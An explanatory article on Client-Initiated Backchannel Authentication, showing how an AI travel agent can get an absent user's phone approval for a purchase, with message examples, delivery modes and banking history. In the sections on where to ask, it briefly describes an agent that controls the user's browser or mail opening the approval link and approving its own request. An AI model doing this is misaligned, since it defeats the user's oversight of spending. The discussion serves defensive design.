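# Asking an absent user to approve an AI agent's action: backchannel consent, how it is tied to the action, and how it is abused

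## Why does an agent need to ask a user who is not there?

Backchannel consent lets software get a person's approval when that person is not present. The software sends a request to a server where the person has an account, the server shows the request on the person's phone, and if the person approves, the software receives a credential it can show to others. The "backchannel" is the direct connection between the software and the server, which bypasses the person's web browser. The main standard is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). It predates AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions through tools on a user's behalf, but it suits them because an agent can keep working for hours after its user has stopped watching.

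Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent in the evening to look for a flight, then closes the laptop and goes to bed. At 03:00 the agent finds a seat for EUR 412.00 on Northwind Air, an invented airline, which will hold the fare until 09:00. The agent needs the user's approval within those six hours, or it will lose the fare.

Auth0, which sells login and authorization software, gives a similar example of an agent that has found a flight and a hotel for a business trip and needs the user's final approval to pay. In its other examples, one agent needs a user's health records to answer a query, and another is about to put a new version of an application into production.

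### OAuth's four roles and its tokens

Applications once used a user's password to act for that user. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could reach far more of the account than it needed. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

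OAuth replaces the shared password with tokens. Hardt's text is still the published standard. Its proposed successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), includes fourteen years of security corrections. It is still a draft, which the working group planned to submit for approval in December 2026.

Four parties take part. The user owns the account and can grant access to it. The client is the registered application that requests access, here the travel program that runs the agent. The authorization server authenticates the user, records consent and issues tokens. The service, here Northwind's booking system, holds what the client wants to reach and accepts or refuses each request according to the token that comes with it. The specifications call the user the "resource owner" and the service the "resource server". An AI model inside the client does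 not change these roles. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which developed CIBA, treats an agent that calls outside services as a client like any other.

To act, the client presents the service with an access token, a string that the client itself need not be able to read. The token expires soon, and the authorization server must make sure that nobody else can produce or alter one. Anyone who holds the basic kind, a "bearer token", can use it, so Hardt and colleagues recommend tying each token to a secret that only the rightful client has.

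A client sends its refresh token only to the authorization server, which exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires. The new token cannot carry more access than the user originally granted. The extent of access is called the scope, and it is written as a list of short strings that the authorization server defines. For example, a client with a read-only scope cannot change anything.

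None of this establishes who the user is, because OAuth does not define how to authenticate a person. OpenID Connect, a separate standard built on OAuth, adds an ID token for this purpose. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines the token as a signed statement from the authorization server that identifies the user and the client it is meant for. The token can also record when and how the user last logged in.

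### The browser redirect, and where it stops

A client usually gets its tokens by way of the user's browser. Had the user been awake, with the travel program open on the laptop, the exchange would have gone like this:

1. The client sends the browser to the authorization server. The request contains the client's identifier, the scope it wants, a return address, and a value computed from a fresh secret that the client keeps to itself.
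2. The authorization server logs the user in through the browser and establishes whether the user grants or denies the request.
3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code, a temporary credential that should last ten minutes at most.
4. The client sends this code straight to the authorization server, together with the secret from step 1, and proves its own identity if it can.
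5. The server checks that everything matches and returns an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.

The user's password goes only to the authorization server, so the client never receives it. The server sends the access token directly to the client, without passing it through the browser.

At 03:00 the exchange stops at step 1. The travel program can compose the address, but it has no browser to send there, and Hardt and colleagues require that the client in this flow be able to interact with the user's browser. OpenID Connect has a silent variant, in which the client forbids the server to display any page. It works only if the user is already logged in and has consented. Otherwise the server returns an error such as `login_required` or `interaction_required`. The client can therefore use this variant to check whether an earlier consent still stands, but not to obtain a new one.

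OAuth does let a client *act* while the user is away. The client can request a scope called `offline_access` to get a refresh token, which Sakimura and colleagues intend for use when the user is not present. The server must obtain consent for this beforehand. So the travel program may well hold a working credential at 03:00, and if that credential covers purchases, it can buy the ticket. But it cannot ask the user a new question. In *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) gave this as their reason for adding CIBA, since the existing flows relied on redirects and needed the user to do something on the starting device, where the request begins.

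South finds that OAuth works well when the user is present and everything happens inside one organization, but that it may fall short when an agent acts hours or days after its instructions. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe OAuth as designed for "humans at browsers" and structurally unable to govern agents that start further agents without human oversight. South's description fits the Northwind ticket better, because the case has one user, one client and one purchase, and Otsuka and colleagues grant that OAuth handles single-step delegation well. The agent still needs a way to reach the absent user.

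### Why permission to buy does not settle this purchase

A single OAuth screen can combine a login with a grant of access, but completing it doesn't by itself show that the user approved a particular purchase. In the 03:00 case, logging in to the authorization server established who the user was. Connecting the travel program granted it access in advance, perhaps to search fares and make purchases. Neither step was a decision to buy this seat at this price. South frames the service's question in these specific terms: may this agent take this action, for this person, now?

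Suppose the advance grant included a scope called "make purchases". Northwind's system would accept the order for EUR 412.00, but it would also accept one for EUR 4,120.00, for the wrong day or for two seats, because the scope is a fixed string that cannot specify a price, date or passenger. The authorization server could define a new string for every purchase, but each one would need approval while the user is still asleep.

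A valid token is not good evidence that the user has recently seen a consent prompt. Hardt and colleagues allow the authorization server to establish approval "via other means" than asking the user, and to skip the prompt on later requests from a client whose identity it trusts. These allowances are sensible for a calendar application that reconnects every morning, but they make a token poor evidence that the user wanted a particular ticket.

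The problem is worse with agents than with ordinary software. A person who presses "Buy" on an airline's website has the flight and the price on the screen. An agent may have only the instruction "find me something cheap for the conference" and a forwarded email, and must infer the rest. South regards this ambiguity as a primary reason why agents need new forms of authorization. Even without an attacker, the agent can infer wrongly, for example by choosing a cheap flight that lands after the conference has opened.

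A tighter grant would help, such as one that allowed only flights under EUR 450 on certain dates. South argues that limits of this kind have to replace case-by-case approval for agents that make hundreds of small calls in a few seconds. But such limits still cover only what the user thought to write down the evening before.

### What an approval has to establish

Imagine that the agent buys the ticket and the user complains a week later, "I never wanted this." Whoever has to settle the complaint will want to know:

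- Who approved the purchase?
- What exactly did that person approve?
- Could the agent have produced the approval itself?

An ID token largely establishes who the user is, since it identifies the account and can include the time and method of the login. It need not contain anything about the purchase, so the amount and the payee have to come from somewhere else. Auth0 contrasts a request that reads "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp" with a generic prompt. A user who accepts the generic prompt has not agreed to a specific amount or payee. Even when the request is specific, something must also stop the client from using the approval for a different purchase. Action binding does this by making an approval valid only for the exact action the user saw.

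OAuth already prevents the client from forging a token. But if the agent can submit a false approval, the authorization server will issue a genuine token in response. Preventing this depends largely on where the user approves or refuses the request.

### Three places to ask

The simplest place to ask for approval is the agent's own chat window. The agent writes that it has found a flight for EUR 412.00, and the user replies over breakfast. Chat works well for settling preferences because the user can ask about baggage or propose another day, which no approval screen handles as well. However, the reply is weak proof of approval because it goes only to the client, and Northwind and the authorization server have to rely on the client's report of it. The client could report an approval the user never gave, either because of a bug or because the model took "looks good, but is there one on Thursday?"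 for a yes. The chat also doesn't show who typed the reply, since anyone at an open laptop could have done it.

The agent can instead send the user to a web page outside its control. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting AI models to tools, has an extension for this. South describes how a tool's server can direct the user to a trusted web address for logins, payments and other steps that must not pass through the client. The user logs in and decides there, so the client learns the result without taking part in the decision. But the user still has to open the page, and won't see a link sent in a chat at 03:00 until they next look at the chat.

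Some agents operate a browser themselves, and South points out that a service can hardly tell their actions from the user's. If the user is already logged in in that browser, the agent might be able to open the approval page and approve its own request. This would be much harder if the page required a fresh fingerprint or security key check.

The remaining place is the user's phone, by way of the authorization server, which is what CIBA provides. The travel program contacts the server directly and identifies the user, the server notifies the phone, and the user authenticates and decides there. No browser has to be open anywhere. The program can lodge its request at 03:00 and carry on with other work, and the decision happens on a device that the agent does not normally control. (OAuth's device authorization grant also involves a second device, but there the user has to begin by typing or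 scanning a code, which is no help with someone asleep.)

Approval by phone and approval on a web page can overlap. Auth0 can deliver a CIBA request as a notification to a phone app or as an email with a link that opens a browser. Auth0 recommends the app because email is more open to phishing, and customers have to switch the email option on themselves. The app is also preferable when the agent can read the user's mail and operate the user's browser, because the agent might then open the link and approve its own request.

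Otsuka and colleagues object that approval through CIBA cannot keep up with the rate at which autonomous agents act. This is a serious problem for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions an hour, but it matters little for the purchase of one airline ticket. A more immediate problem is that the user's phone may be on silent. The server can deliver the request at 03:00, and the user may not see it until 07:00 or 09:30, by which time Northwind has released the fare.

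## How does a backchannel approval request work, message by message?

CIBA Core 1.0 (Fernandez et al., final specification, 1 September 2021) defines the messages in a CIBA request. Suppose the travel program requests approval for the Northwind ticket at 03:00 and the user answers at 07:30.

Before the client sends any approval request, the server publishes the address of its backchannel endpoint, where requests go, and a list of the delivery modes it supports. The client also registers with the server in advance, specifying how it will authenticate itself and how it will receive results. It can register only one delivery mode: poll, ping or push.

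### The request at 03:00

The client sends an ordinary HTTPS form submission. With invented values, and without the percent-encoding that a real one needs, it looks like this:

```
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

scope=openid flights:buy
&id_token_hint=eyJhbGciOi...
&binding_message=NW-7K2P
&requested_expiry=21600
&client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-bearer
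&client_assertion=eyJ0eXAiOi...
```

The scope must include `openid`, because CIBA builds on OpenID Connect. This server would have defined the other string, `flights:buy`, itself. Core 1.0 has no parameter for a price or a payee, though it lets other specifications add parameters. Connect2id's *Back-channel authentication endpoint (CIBA)*, the documentation of a commercial authorization server, describes one such addition, authorization details, which a client can send to describe the requested access as structured data. A client that sends them may leave out the scope.

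The client also has to identify the user, since there is no browser in which the user could log in. It sends exactly one of three hints:

- `login_hint` is a plain identifier such as an email address, phone number or username.
- `id_token_hint` is an ID token that the server issued to this client earlier.
- `login_hint_token` is a token that identifies the user in a format each deployment defines for itself. Its issuer should sign it, so that the server can check where the hint came from and rogue clients cannot use the endpoint to collect user identifiers.

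The server returns an error unless the client sends exactly one hint. The travel program probably still has the ID token from when the user first connected it, which it can send as the hint. That token may have expired by 03:00, but the server should accept expired ones for a reasonable period, after checking that it issued the token to this client. An ID token can also protect the user's privacy better than an email address, which is the same everywhere, if it contains a pairwise identifier, a pseudonym that differs from client to client.

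The binding message is a short text meant to appear on both the starting device and the phone, so that the user can match them. Fernandez and colleagues suggest something like a random code. At 03:00 nobody is looking at the starting device, so the user has nothing to match the code against, and a developer may prefer to use the field to describe the purchase. The maximum length depends on the server. Ping Identity's *Backchannel request grant*, the guide to its PingAM server, gives a limit of 100 characters and an example message that asks about moving £50 between two named accounts. For PingFederate, another of the company's servers, *Client-initiated backchannel authentication endpoint* describes an alphanumeric message of 1 to 20 characters. "Northwind EUR 412.00" would use all 20, and the server might not accept the spaces and the full stop. A server that rejects a message returns `invalid_binding_message`,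 so a client that works with several providers may need to write a different text for each.

The client uses `requested_expiry` to propose how long the request should stay open. Here the value is 21,600 seconds, the six hours for which Northwind holds the fare. The server can ignore the proposal. Connect2id caps it at a configured maximum, and PingFederate uses it only if it is shorter than the server's own limit.

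The request above leaves out two optional fields. The client can use `acr_values` to list the kinds of authentication it would prefer, such as a fingerprint. The `user_code` field holds a secret, such as a PIN, that the user has agreed with the server, and is meant to stop unsolicited requests from reaching the phone. It works badly when the user is absent, because the client has to ask the user for the code each time and must not store it. The travel program could not supply one at 03:00. Servers can exempt clients that have already established who the user is, and Connect2id discourages using the code and recommends a `login_hint_token` instead.

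### How the client proves its own identity

The client authenticates itself on each direct call to the server, using the method it registered. Fernandez and colleagues recommend public-key methods over shared secrets. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, a developer guide from another vendor, notes that CIBA does not support public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a credential secret. An app installed on the user's laptop is usually a public client. The travel program therefore makes its CIBA calls from its own server, which it also needs in order to run after the user closes the laptop.

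One public-key method is mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate as it opens the connection. Another is `private_key_jwt`, in which the client signs a statement, the `client_assertion` in the request above. The statement identifies the client and the intended server, called the audience.

The 2021 text was too lenient about the audience, requiring servers to accept any of three values: the server's issuer identifier (a single address that stands for the server as a whole), the address of its token endpoint, or the address of its backchannel endpoint. In 2024 researchers at the University of Stuttgart found an attack on clients that deal with more than one authorization server. A malicious server publishes an honest server's token endpoint as its own. The client signs a statement with that address as the audience and sends it to the malicious server, which uses it to impersonate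 the client to the honest server. According to Jones (2026), in *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability*, the researchers first reported the attack on 20 September 2024 and warned two weeks later that CIBA was also vulnerable.

The attack works only if the attacker controls an authorization server that the client uses and the client has the same identifier at both servers. Mutual TLS prevents the attack if the certificate has to match the client. The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported no known compromises. Still, an agent's client that connects to dozens of services probably comes closer to meeting these conditions than a shop with a single login provider.

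*Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by allowing only the issuer identifier as the audience and requiring the server to reject any statement with another audience or more than one. The IESG, the body that approves internet standards, has approved that text as a Proposed Standard. A first draft of matching corrections to CIBA itself came out in January 2025 (Jones, *Initial CIBA Core errata 1 draft published*, 2025). Anyone who builds a client from the 2021 text should use the issuer identifier and ignore the other two options.

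### Signing the request itself

Signing the request is separate from authenticating the client. To sign a request, the client puts all the parameters into one signed token and sends it in a field called `request`. The token also contains the client's identifier, the server's issuer identifier, a unique number, the time of signing, and the period during which the server may accept it. No CIBA parameter may appear outside the token, so nobody can add a different binding message alongside the signed one.

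Core 1.0 makes signing the request optional, but some products require it. Ping Identity's reference page for its cloud service, */oauth2/bc-authorize*, shows the error that an unsigned request produces. According to the same page, the service also rejects a signed request whose expiry is more than 30 minutes ahead. This limits how long the client has to submit the request, not how long the user has to answer.

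A signed request would also help if the user complains about the ticket a week later, as in the earlier example. The server can keep the token as proof of what the client requested at 03:00. The token doesn't prove what the user saw on the phone, because only the client signed it.

### The server's immediate reply

The server authenticates the client, checks the signature if there is one, validates the parameters and works out which user the hint refers to. Then it replies, without waiting for the user, with HTTP status 200 and a short JSON body:

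```
{
  "expires_in": 21600,
  "interval": 5,
  "auth_req_id": "q3Zt8mVn-2fYcR71sLxKdA"
}
```

The `auth_req_id` identifies this request from now on. It must contain at least 128 bits of randomness, which makes it infeasible to guess. Stealing it isn't enough to collect the tokens, because the server releases them only to the client that opened the request.

`expires_in` is the request's lifetime in seconds, counted from when the server received it. The client should read this value rather than assume it got the lifetime it proposed. Six hours is a generous assumption, given that the lifetime is 120 seconds in the specification's sample reply, 600 in those from Connect2id and PingAM, and 900 in Curity's. A request sent at 03:00 with a ten-minute lifetime would expire long before the user woke up.

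`interval` is the minimum number of seconds between the client's polling calls. If the server leaves it out, the client must use 5.

The server can reject the request at this point with an error. `unknown_user_id` means it could not match the hint to a user, and `missing_user_code` means the request lacks a code that this user requires. The server can also return `access_denied` with HTTP status 403. The user has not yet seen the request, so this refusal comes from a rule that the user or the provider set up beforehand.

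### The decision on the phone, and the tokens

The server now chooses a way to reach the user, who wakes at 07:30 and finds a notification. Fernandez and colleagues require the server to authenticate the user and then obtain a decision. Both can happen in one gesture, as in PingAM's flow, where the user might press a button in an authenticator app or give a fingerprint.

Unless the client uses push delivery, it collects the result from the server's token endpoint, the same place where OAuth clients exchange authorization codes:

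```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:openid:params:grant-type:ciba
&auth_req_id=q3Zt8mVn-2fYcR71sLxKdA
&client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-bearer
&client_assertion=eyJ0eXAiOi...
```

If the user has approved, the server answers with status 200 and the tokens:

```
{
  "access_token": "Zx81fPq0...",
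  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 300,
  "id_token": "eyJhbGciOi..."
}
```

This `expires_in` is the lifetime of the access token and is unrelated to the six hours. The client has five minutes to present the token to Northwind and buy the seat. After that, it would need a new token.

The client can redeem the `auth_req_id` only once, so one approval yields one set of tokens. But if Northwind checks only the scope, the client could still buy two tickets in those five minutes, because `flights:buy` is as broad as the "make purchases" scope in the earlier example. The server may also include a refresh token, though leaving it out is better for a single purchase.

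According to Auth0's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, Auth0 does not store a CIBA approval as a lasting grant. If the same client later requests the same scopes through a browser login, Auth0 asks the user for consent again.

### Poll, ping and push

In poll mode, the client calls the token endpoint repeatedly until the response changes. This mode requires the least of the client, which needs no public address and only has to store the `auth_req_id` and run a timer.

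In ping mode the server tells the client when to collect. The client registers an HTTPS address for this in advance and sends a secret, the `client_notification_token`, with each request. When the user decides, the server calls the address:

```
POST /ciba-callback HTTP/1.1
Host: travel.example
Authorization: Bearer 5hT9wQx2...
Content-Type: application/json

{ "auth_req_id": "q3Zt8mVn-2fYcR71sLxKdA" }
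```

The client checks that the secret is the one it sent with this request, then makes a normal token call. The callback contains no tokens, so an eavesdropper who reads it gains little. It doesn't reveal the decision either, because the server sends the same message whether authentication succeeds or fails.

In push mode the server sends the tokens themselves to the client's registered address, and the client never calls the token endpoint. The other modes require the client to authenticate itself to get the tokens, but in push mode whoever controls the registered address receives them. Fernandez and colleagues therefore advise the server to make sure that the address belongs to the client, but they do not define how.

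The client, for its part, needs to know that nobody has tampered with the delivery. The server puts three extra values into the signed ID token:

```
{
  "at_hash": "<hash of the access token>",
  "urn:openid:params:jwt:claim:rt_hash": "<hash of the refresh token>",
  "urn:openid:params:jwt:claim:auth_req_id": "q3Zt8mVn-2fYcR71sLxKdA"
}
```

The client verifies the server's signature on the ID token, then computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the access token it received and compares it with the `at_hash` value in the ID token. If someone swapped the access token in transit, the two will differ. The client checks any refresh token the same way, and checks that the `auth_req_id` in the ID token matches the one in the delivery. These checks stop an attacker from attaching one request's tokens to another.

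The hashes don't prevent the theft of a bearer token, so Fernandez and colleagues suggest tying a pushed token to a key, such as the one in the certificate the client presented when it opened the request. The server has to record the key at 03:00 because a push client makes no later call in which to present one.

A lost callback is also harder to recover from in push mode than in ping mode. Suppose the travel program's server is restarting at 07:30. A ping client may also poll, so it can check the token endpoint when it comes back up and still have the ticket by 09:00. A push client can't do this, because the token endpoint rejects its requests with `unauthorized_client`. Fernandez and colleagues do not define how to handle failed callbacks and expect that an administrator will probably have to step in. For an approval with a deadline, ping seems safer.

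### Four and a half hours in numbers

A client that polls every 5 seconds from 03:00 to 07:30 (16,200 seconds) makes about 3,240 calls, and all but the last return a response that the request is still pending. At the 2-second interval in PingAM's example, it would make 8,100.

Long polling reduces the count. The server holds each call open until the user decides or a timeout passes, for which Fernandez and colleagues recommend 30 seconds. Since the 5-second interval runs from the moment the client *sends* a call, it has long passed when the answer arrives, and the client may call again at once. That makes about 540 calls. (Curity's guide takes the 30 seconds for a recommended pause between calls, but in the specification it is the time a client should be prepared to wait for a response.)

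| Delivery | Calls from client to server | Calls from server to client |
|---|---|---|
| Poll every 5 seconds | about 3,240 | 0 |
| Long polling, 30 seconds | about 540 | 0 |
| Ping | 1 | 1 |
| Push | 0 | 1 |

The table leaves out the opening request, which is the same in every mode.

For one ticket the difference hardly matters, because 3,240 small calls are a light load for any server, but the calls add up for a provider with many sleeping users. Auth0, whose clients poll, allows each customer account up to 5,000 pending requests at a time. A customer at that limit who polled for each request every 5 seconds would make 1,000 calls a second, nearly all of them pointless. Janssen's *CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication)*, the manual of an open-source authorization server, recommends ping or push in production for this reason. It also mentions the delay that polling adds, but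 here the delay is at most 5 seconds, which doesn't matter because Northwind holds the fare until 09:00.

### Pending, slow down, expired, denied

Until the user decides, each polling call gets an error, which in this case is no sign of trouble:

```
HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request
Content-Type: application/json

{ "error": "authorization_pending" }
```

The client has to read the error code and act on it, because software that treats every status 400 as a failure would stop at its first call.

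`slow_down` also means that the request is still open, but the client must add at least 5 seconds to its interval for this call and all later ones. If the server sent it at the start of the night, the interval would rise from 5 to 10 seconds and the total would fall from 3,240 calls to about 1,620. A client that keeps calling too fast, for example because of a bug in its polling loop, may get `invalid_request` and must then stop using that `auth_req_id`. If the user then approved the ticket at 07:30, the client would have no permitted way to collect the tokens.

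`expired_token` means the request's lifetime ran out, and the client has to open a new request if it still needs an answer. The server doesn't have to notify the client about an expired request in ping or push mode, so clients in both modes should store the lifetime from the first reply and track the expiry themselves.

An `access_denied` error from the token endpoint means that the user refused, but it does not include a reason. The user may have found EUR 412.00 too expensive or been alarmed by a request they didn't recognise, and the agent would need to ask in the chat to find out. The agent should at least distinguish a refusal from an expired request, since a user who slept through the notification has not refused. CIBA does not prevent a client from sending the same request again after a refusal, so avoiding repeated requests depends on the client's developer and any limits the provider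 sets.

A push client receives refusals at its registered address, along with one further code, `transaction_failed`, for unexpected faults on the server.

### What the provider decides

Fernandez and colleagues define the messages between the client and the server in detail but say very little about those between the server and the user. The server must be able to start an authentication on another device, "typically" by opening a session on the user's phone, and the provider decides the rest.

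Providers other than Auth0 have their own ways to reach the phone. IBM can send a push notification to its own authenticator app or a link by SMS, according to its *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*. Janssen's server has no built-in method and runs a script that the operator supplies, which might use a push service, SMS or email. All of these can conform to CIBA, but an SMS link gives the user much less assurance of where the request came from than a notification inside a known app.

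The provider also decides how strongly to authenticate the user, though the client can state a preference in `acr_values`. The provider should report in the ID token what kind of authentication took place, and a client that needs a particular kind has to check for it. The travel program might request a fingerprint and get an approval that someone gave by pressing a button on an unlocked phone.

Some providers compare the location of the device that starts the request with that of the user's phone. Fernandez and colleagues mention that a client could send the starting device's location to the server for this check, but they define no format for it. Connect2id has added a field for such details. The check makes sense for a customer at a shop counter, but it makes very little sense for an agent running in a data centre.

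What the user reads on the phone also varies by provider. PingAM's server puts the binding message in the notification, so the client writes the text that the user sees. Janssen's manual warns that a malicious client could use this field to display arbitrary content, and advises operators to restrict its length and characters. With Auth0, the phone fetches the authorization details from Auth0's server and displays them. Core 1.0 doesn't require either approach, or require the screen to show a price or a payee. A server could send a notification that reads "Approve request from Travel Program?" and issue the token that buys the ticket once the user taps yes.

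## Where did this flow come from, and what did banks change?

Employees of two mobile phone operators wrote CIBA, which is often mistaken for a banking standard. Fernandez, Walter and Nennker (2017) set out the flow in *OpenID Connect MODRNA Client initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow 1.0*, a draft dated 6 March 2017 for MODRNA, the OpenID Foundation's working group for mobile operators. Fernandez worked for Telefonica and the other two for Deutsche Telekom.

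### The mobile operators' draft

An operator was well placed to offer such a service because it already knew each customer's number and could reach the phone directly. The draft's privacy section is mostly about phone numbers. Users might not want to give a client their number, for fear of automated calls or a leak, so the client could identify the user with an encrypted token that hid the number from it.

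In the draft's two examples, a call-centre worker needs to authenticate a caller, and a bank teller needs to authenticate a customer in a branch. The bank in the second example is the client, presumably asking an operator to confirm who the customer is. When banks later adopted CIBA, they ran the authorization server themselves, and other companies became the clients.

The final text of 2021 differs from the draft in several ways:

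| | March 2017 draft | September 2021 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | polling, or notification with the tokens (now called push) | poll, ping or push |
| Examples | call centre, bank branch | the same two, and a payment at a shop terminal |
| Starting device | probably the user's browser | possibly someone else's device, such as a petrol pump |
| Who starts the flow | the client | the user, according to the abstract |
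| Signed requests and user codes | neither | both, as options |
| Lifetime in the sample reply | 3,600 seconds | 120 seconds |

For an agent, the most important change is who starts the flow. The 2017 text assumes that the user is not dealing with the client through any device. In the 2021 abstract, the user starts the flow on one device and approves it on another, as a shopper at a till would. However, Fernandez and colleagues kept the older idea in their introduction, where the client starts the flow and the user does nothing on the starting device. The Northwind request at 03:00 fits the introduction much better than the abstract.

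The draft also had weaker security requirements. The server pushed tokens to the client without the hashes that now let the client check them, and request identifiers had to be unique but did not have to be hard to guess.

### Why banks wanted it

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) lets customers use third parties, such as budgeting apps and payment companies, to read their bank accounts or pay from them. The Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), which wrote the UK's open banking standards, explains in *P4 • Authentication step aligned to PSD2* (2018) why this led to CIBA.

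Under the technical standards that accompany PSD2, a bank must let third parties rely on all the authentication procedures it offers its own customers, and it must not put obstacles in their way. The European Banking Authority took this to cover every method, so customers who can log in with a fingerprint in the bank's app must be able to do the same when they come through a third party. A browser redirect makes this possible for someone using a website or an app, but not for someone at a card terminal, on a telephone call or talking to a smart speaker. OBIE concluded that only "decoupled" authentication, the banks' term for approval on a separate device, would work in those cases.

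The pressure reached the OpenID Foundation's FAPI (originally Financial-grade API) working group, which writes stricter versions of OAuth for banks and other high-risk services. The group's *FAPI WG Meeting Notes (2018-06-20)* (2018) record an even harsher reading of the rules by one participant, Ralph Bragg. He said the rules would make customers give all their credentials to third parties, although the industry had argued that this was insecure. If the group did not provide a better method, UK Open Banking would have to define its own.

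Another participant had proposed a separate flow for shops, because a shop that receives the same identifier at every purchase can link the purchases. Bragg replied that CIBA could avoid this with a one-time QR code. The customer's banking app would show the code, the terminal would scan it and send the payment request, and the bank would ask for approval in the app, which the customer already had open. The other participant agreed that this solved the privacy problem.

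Brian Campbell of Ping Identity thought the concepts in the operators' draft were good, but that the text was too inconsistent to implement reliably. Some of it also applied only to mobile operators. The group chose to fix CIBA instead of writing a competing standard. MODRNA kept the main specification, and FAPI wrote a profile, which is a set of extra rules, for banks. By the 14 December 2018 draft (Fernandez and colleagues), Campbell and Dave Tonge of Moneyhub, a co-chair of the FAPI group, had joined the three operator employees as authors.

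OBIE also described uses outside shops. In one example, a football club sends its members payment requests that they approve in their banking apps. In another, a small business gets a notification of a tax payment and can approve it at any time before the request expires. The customer is absent in both, and the tax payment closely resembles the Northwind ticket. OBIE's method for these cases requires the customer to have linked the two accounts in advance, so that the third party already has an identifier to send.

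### Identifying the user and matching the devices

Tonge explained the flow's weaknesses at workshops in 2018 and 2019. In his 2019 talk he reduced them to two problems: how the client identifies the user to the authorization server, and how the user knows which device or request they are approving.

For the first problem he listed four options:

- A discovery service finds the user's provider and returns an identifier. This works well with mobile operators.
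- The client sends a fixed identifier, such as a phone number, which is open to abuse because other people may know it.
- The authorization server generates an identifier that works only once, like Bragg's QR code.
- The client sends an ID token that it received during an earlier login.

Tonge considered the ID token a good balance between usability and privacy. It suits the travel program, which already has one. But in his sequence the user identifies herself to the client again before each request, for instance by logging in. At 03:00 she does not do this, so the authorization server's only evidence that she wants anything is the client's request.

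The second, harder problem, according to Tonge, is that CIBA provides no way to cryptographically bind the session on the phone to the session on the starting device. In a browser redirect, the client can start with a secret and later use it to check that the answer belongs to the same exchange. In CIBA, nothing has to pass between the starting device and the phone, so no key or signature can prove that the same person is using both. Tonge warned that CIBA "should not be used as a shortcut" where a redirect would work, though he thought it better than some of the decoupled methods already in use.

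In his 2018 talk *Decoupled Flows in OAuth 2.0*, Tonge distinguished two ways the devices can be mismatched. The first is that the wrong person approves, which is difficult in CIBA because the authorization server determines whose phone to contact. The second is that the right person approves a request from the wrong device, which an attacker could trick a user into doing if there is no binding message.

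His 2019 talk offered three remedies. The first is the one-time identifier, which also solves this problem because the user carries it from the phone to the starting device. The second is a binding message, which lets the user compare two screens. The third is to include enough context in the request for the user to decide without comparing anything. Only the third helps someone who is asleep when the request begins, so an absent user must rely almost entirely on how well the phone describes the purchase.

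### The stricter rules for banks

Tonge, Heenan and colleagues published *Financial-grade API*, the profile usually called FAPI-CIBA, on 15 August 2019. Its rules narrow the choices that CIBA leaves open. The introduction gives the example of a customer who wants to authorize a payment at a terminal in a shop or fuel station.

**Every request must be signed.** CIBA places extra trust in the client, because the client can send a prompt to a stranger's phone. The signature lets the bank keep each request as evidence for audits. Protection against tampering was a weaker reason. In *CIBA*, a discussion on the group's issue tracker, Tonge remarked that a direct call from client to server needs a signature less than a request that travels through a browser.

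The signed request may be valid for at most 60 minutes. Like Ping Identity's 30-minute limit, this restricts how long the client has to deliver the request, not how long the user has to answer. In the profile's own example, the signed request is valid for 300 seconds, and in it the client proposes giving the user 120 seconds to respond. The travel program could therefore sign a request at 03:00, deliver it at once and propose six hours for the answer without breaking the rule, if the bank were willing to wait that long.

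**Push delivery is forbidden.** Push mode departs from the usual OAuth practice of having clients collect their tokens, and Tonge and colleagues worried that it might have undiscovered security problems. In the issue tracker, Tonge added that developers were more likely to make mistakes with it and that tying the tokens to the client's key was harder.

Banks have to support polling, which is closest to ordinary OAuth, and may also support ping. Joseph Heenan, who also helped write the profile, objected that polling could leave a customer who had approved a payment waiting five seconds or more for the shop to find out. He suggested that banks without ping should accept a call every 100 milliseconds. Tonge thought that interval was too short, and doubted that a rule about convenience belonged in a security profile. The final rules contain no such limit.

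Only confidential clients, which can keep a credential secret, may use the flow; public clients cannot. Tonge and colleagues give no separate reason for this rule, but it follows from the trust they describe. If people could copy a client's credential out of an app, they could send requests to customers' phones in that client's name, and a signature would prove very little.

**Each request needs a unique authorization context or a binding message.** A fraudster could use a customer's identifier to start a payment at the same moment as the customer. If both requests are for similar access, the customer can tell them apart only by comparing the binding message, a code shown on the phone, with the code on the terminal. The bank may omit the code if the request itself is distinctive enough.

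Tonge and colleagues do not define "unique authorization context". Their example request includes both a £165.88 payment to ACME Inc and a binding message, so it would pass even if the payment details did not count as unique context. "Northwind Air, EUR 412.00" is probably distinctive enough for one ticket. But if a bug made the agent open two requests for the same seat, the user would see two identical screens, and a booking reference would help more than a random code.

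The bank must also authenticate the user strongly enough for what the client will be able to do. CIBA by itself leaves the strength of authentication to the provider. Banks may require information about the device that started the request, such as its location, to help detect fraud.

Members of the OpenID Foundation approved the FAPI-CIBA profile as an Implementer's Draft by 52 votes to 1 (Jones, 2019, *Implementer's Draft of FAPI Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Profile Approved*). An Implementer's Draft is a stable version that companies can build on with some protection against patent claims. More than seven years later, the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI Working Group* page still lists the profile as an Implementer's Draft, while the main FAPI 1.0 and 2.0 profiles are final. The page also lists a formal security analysis from October 2023 that covers FAPI-CIBA.

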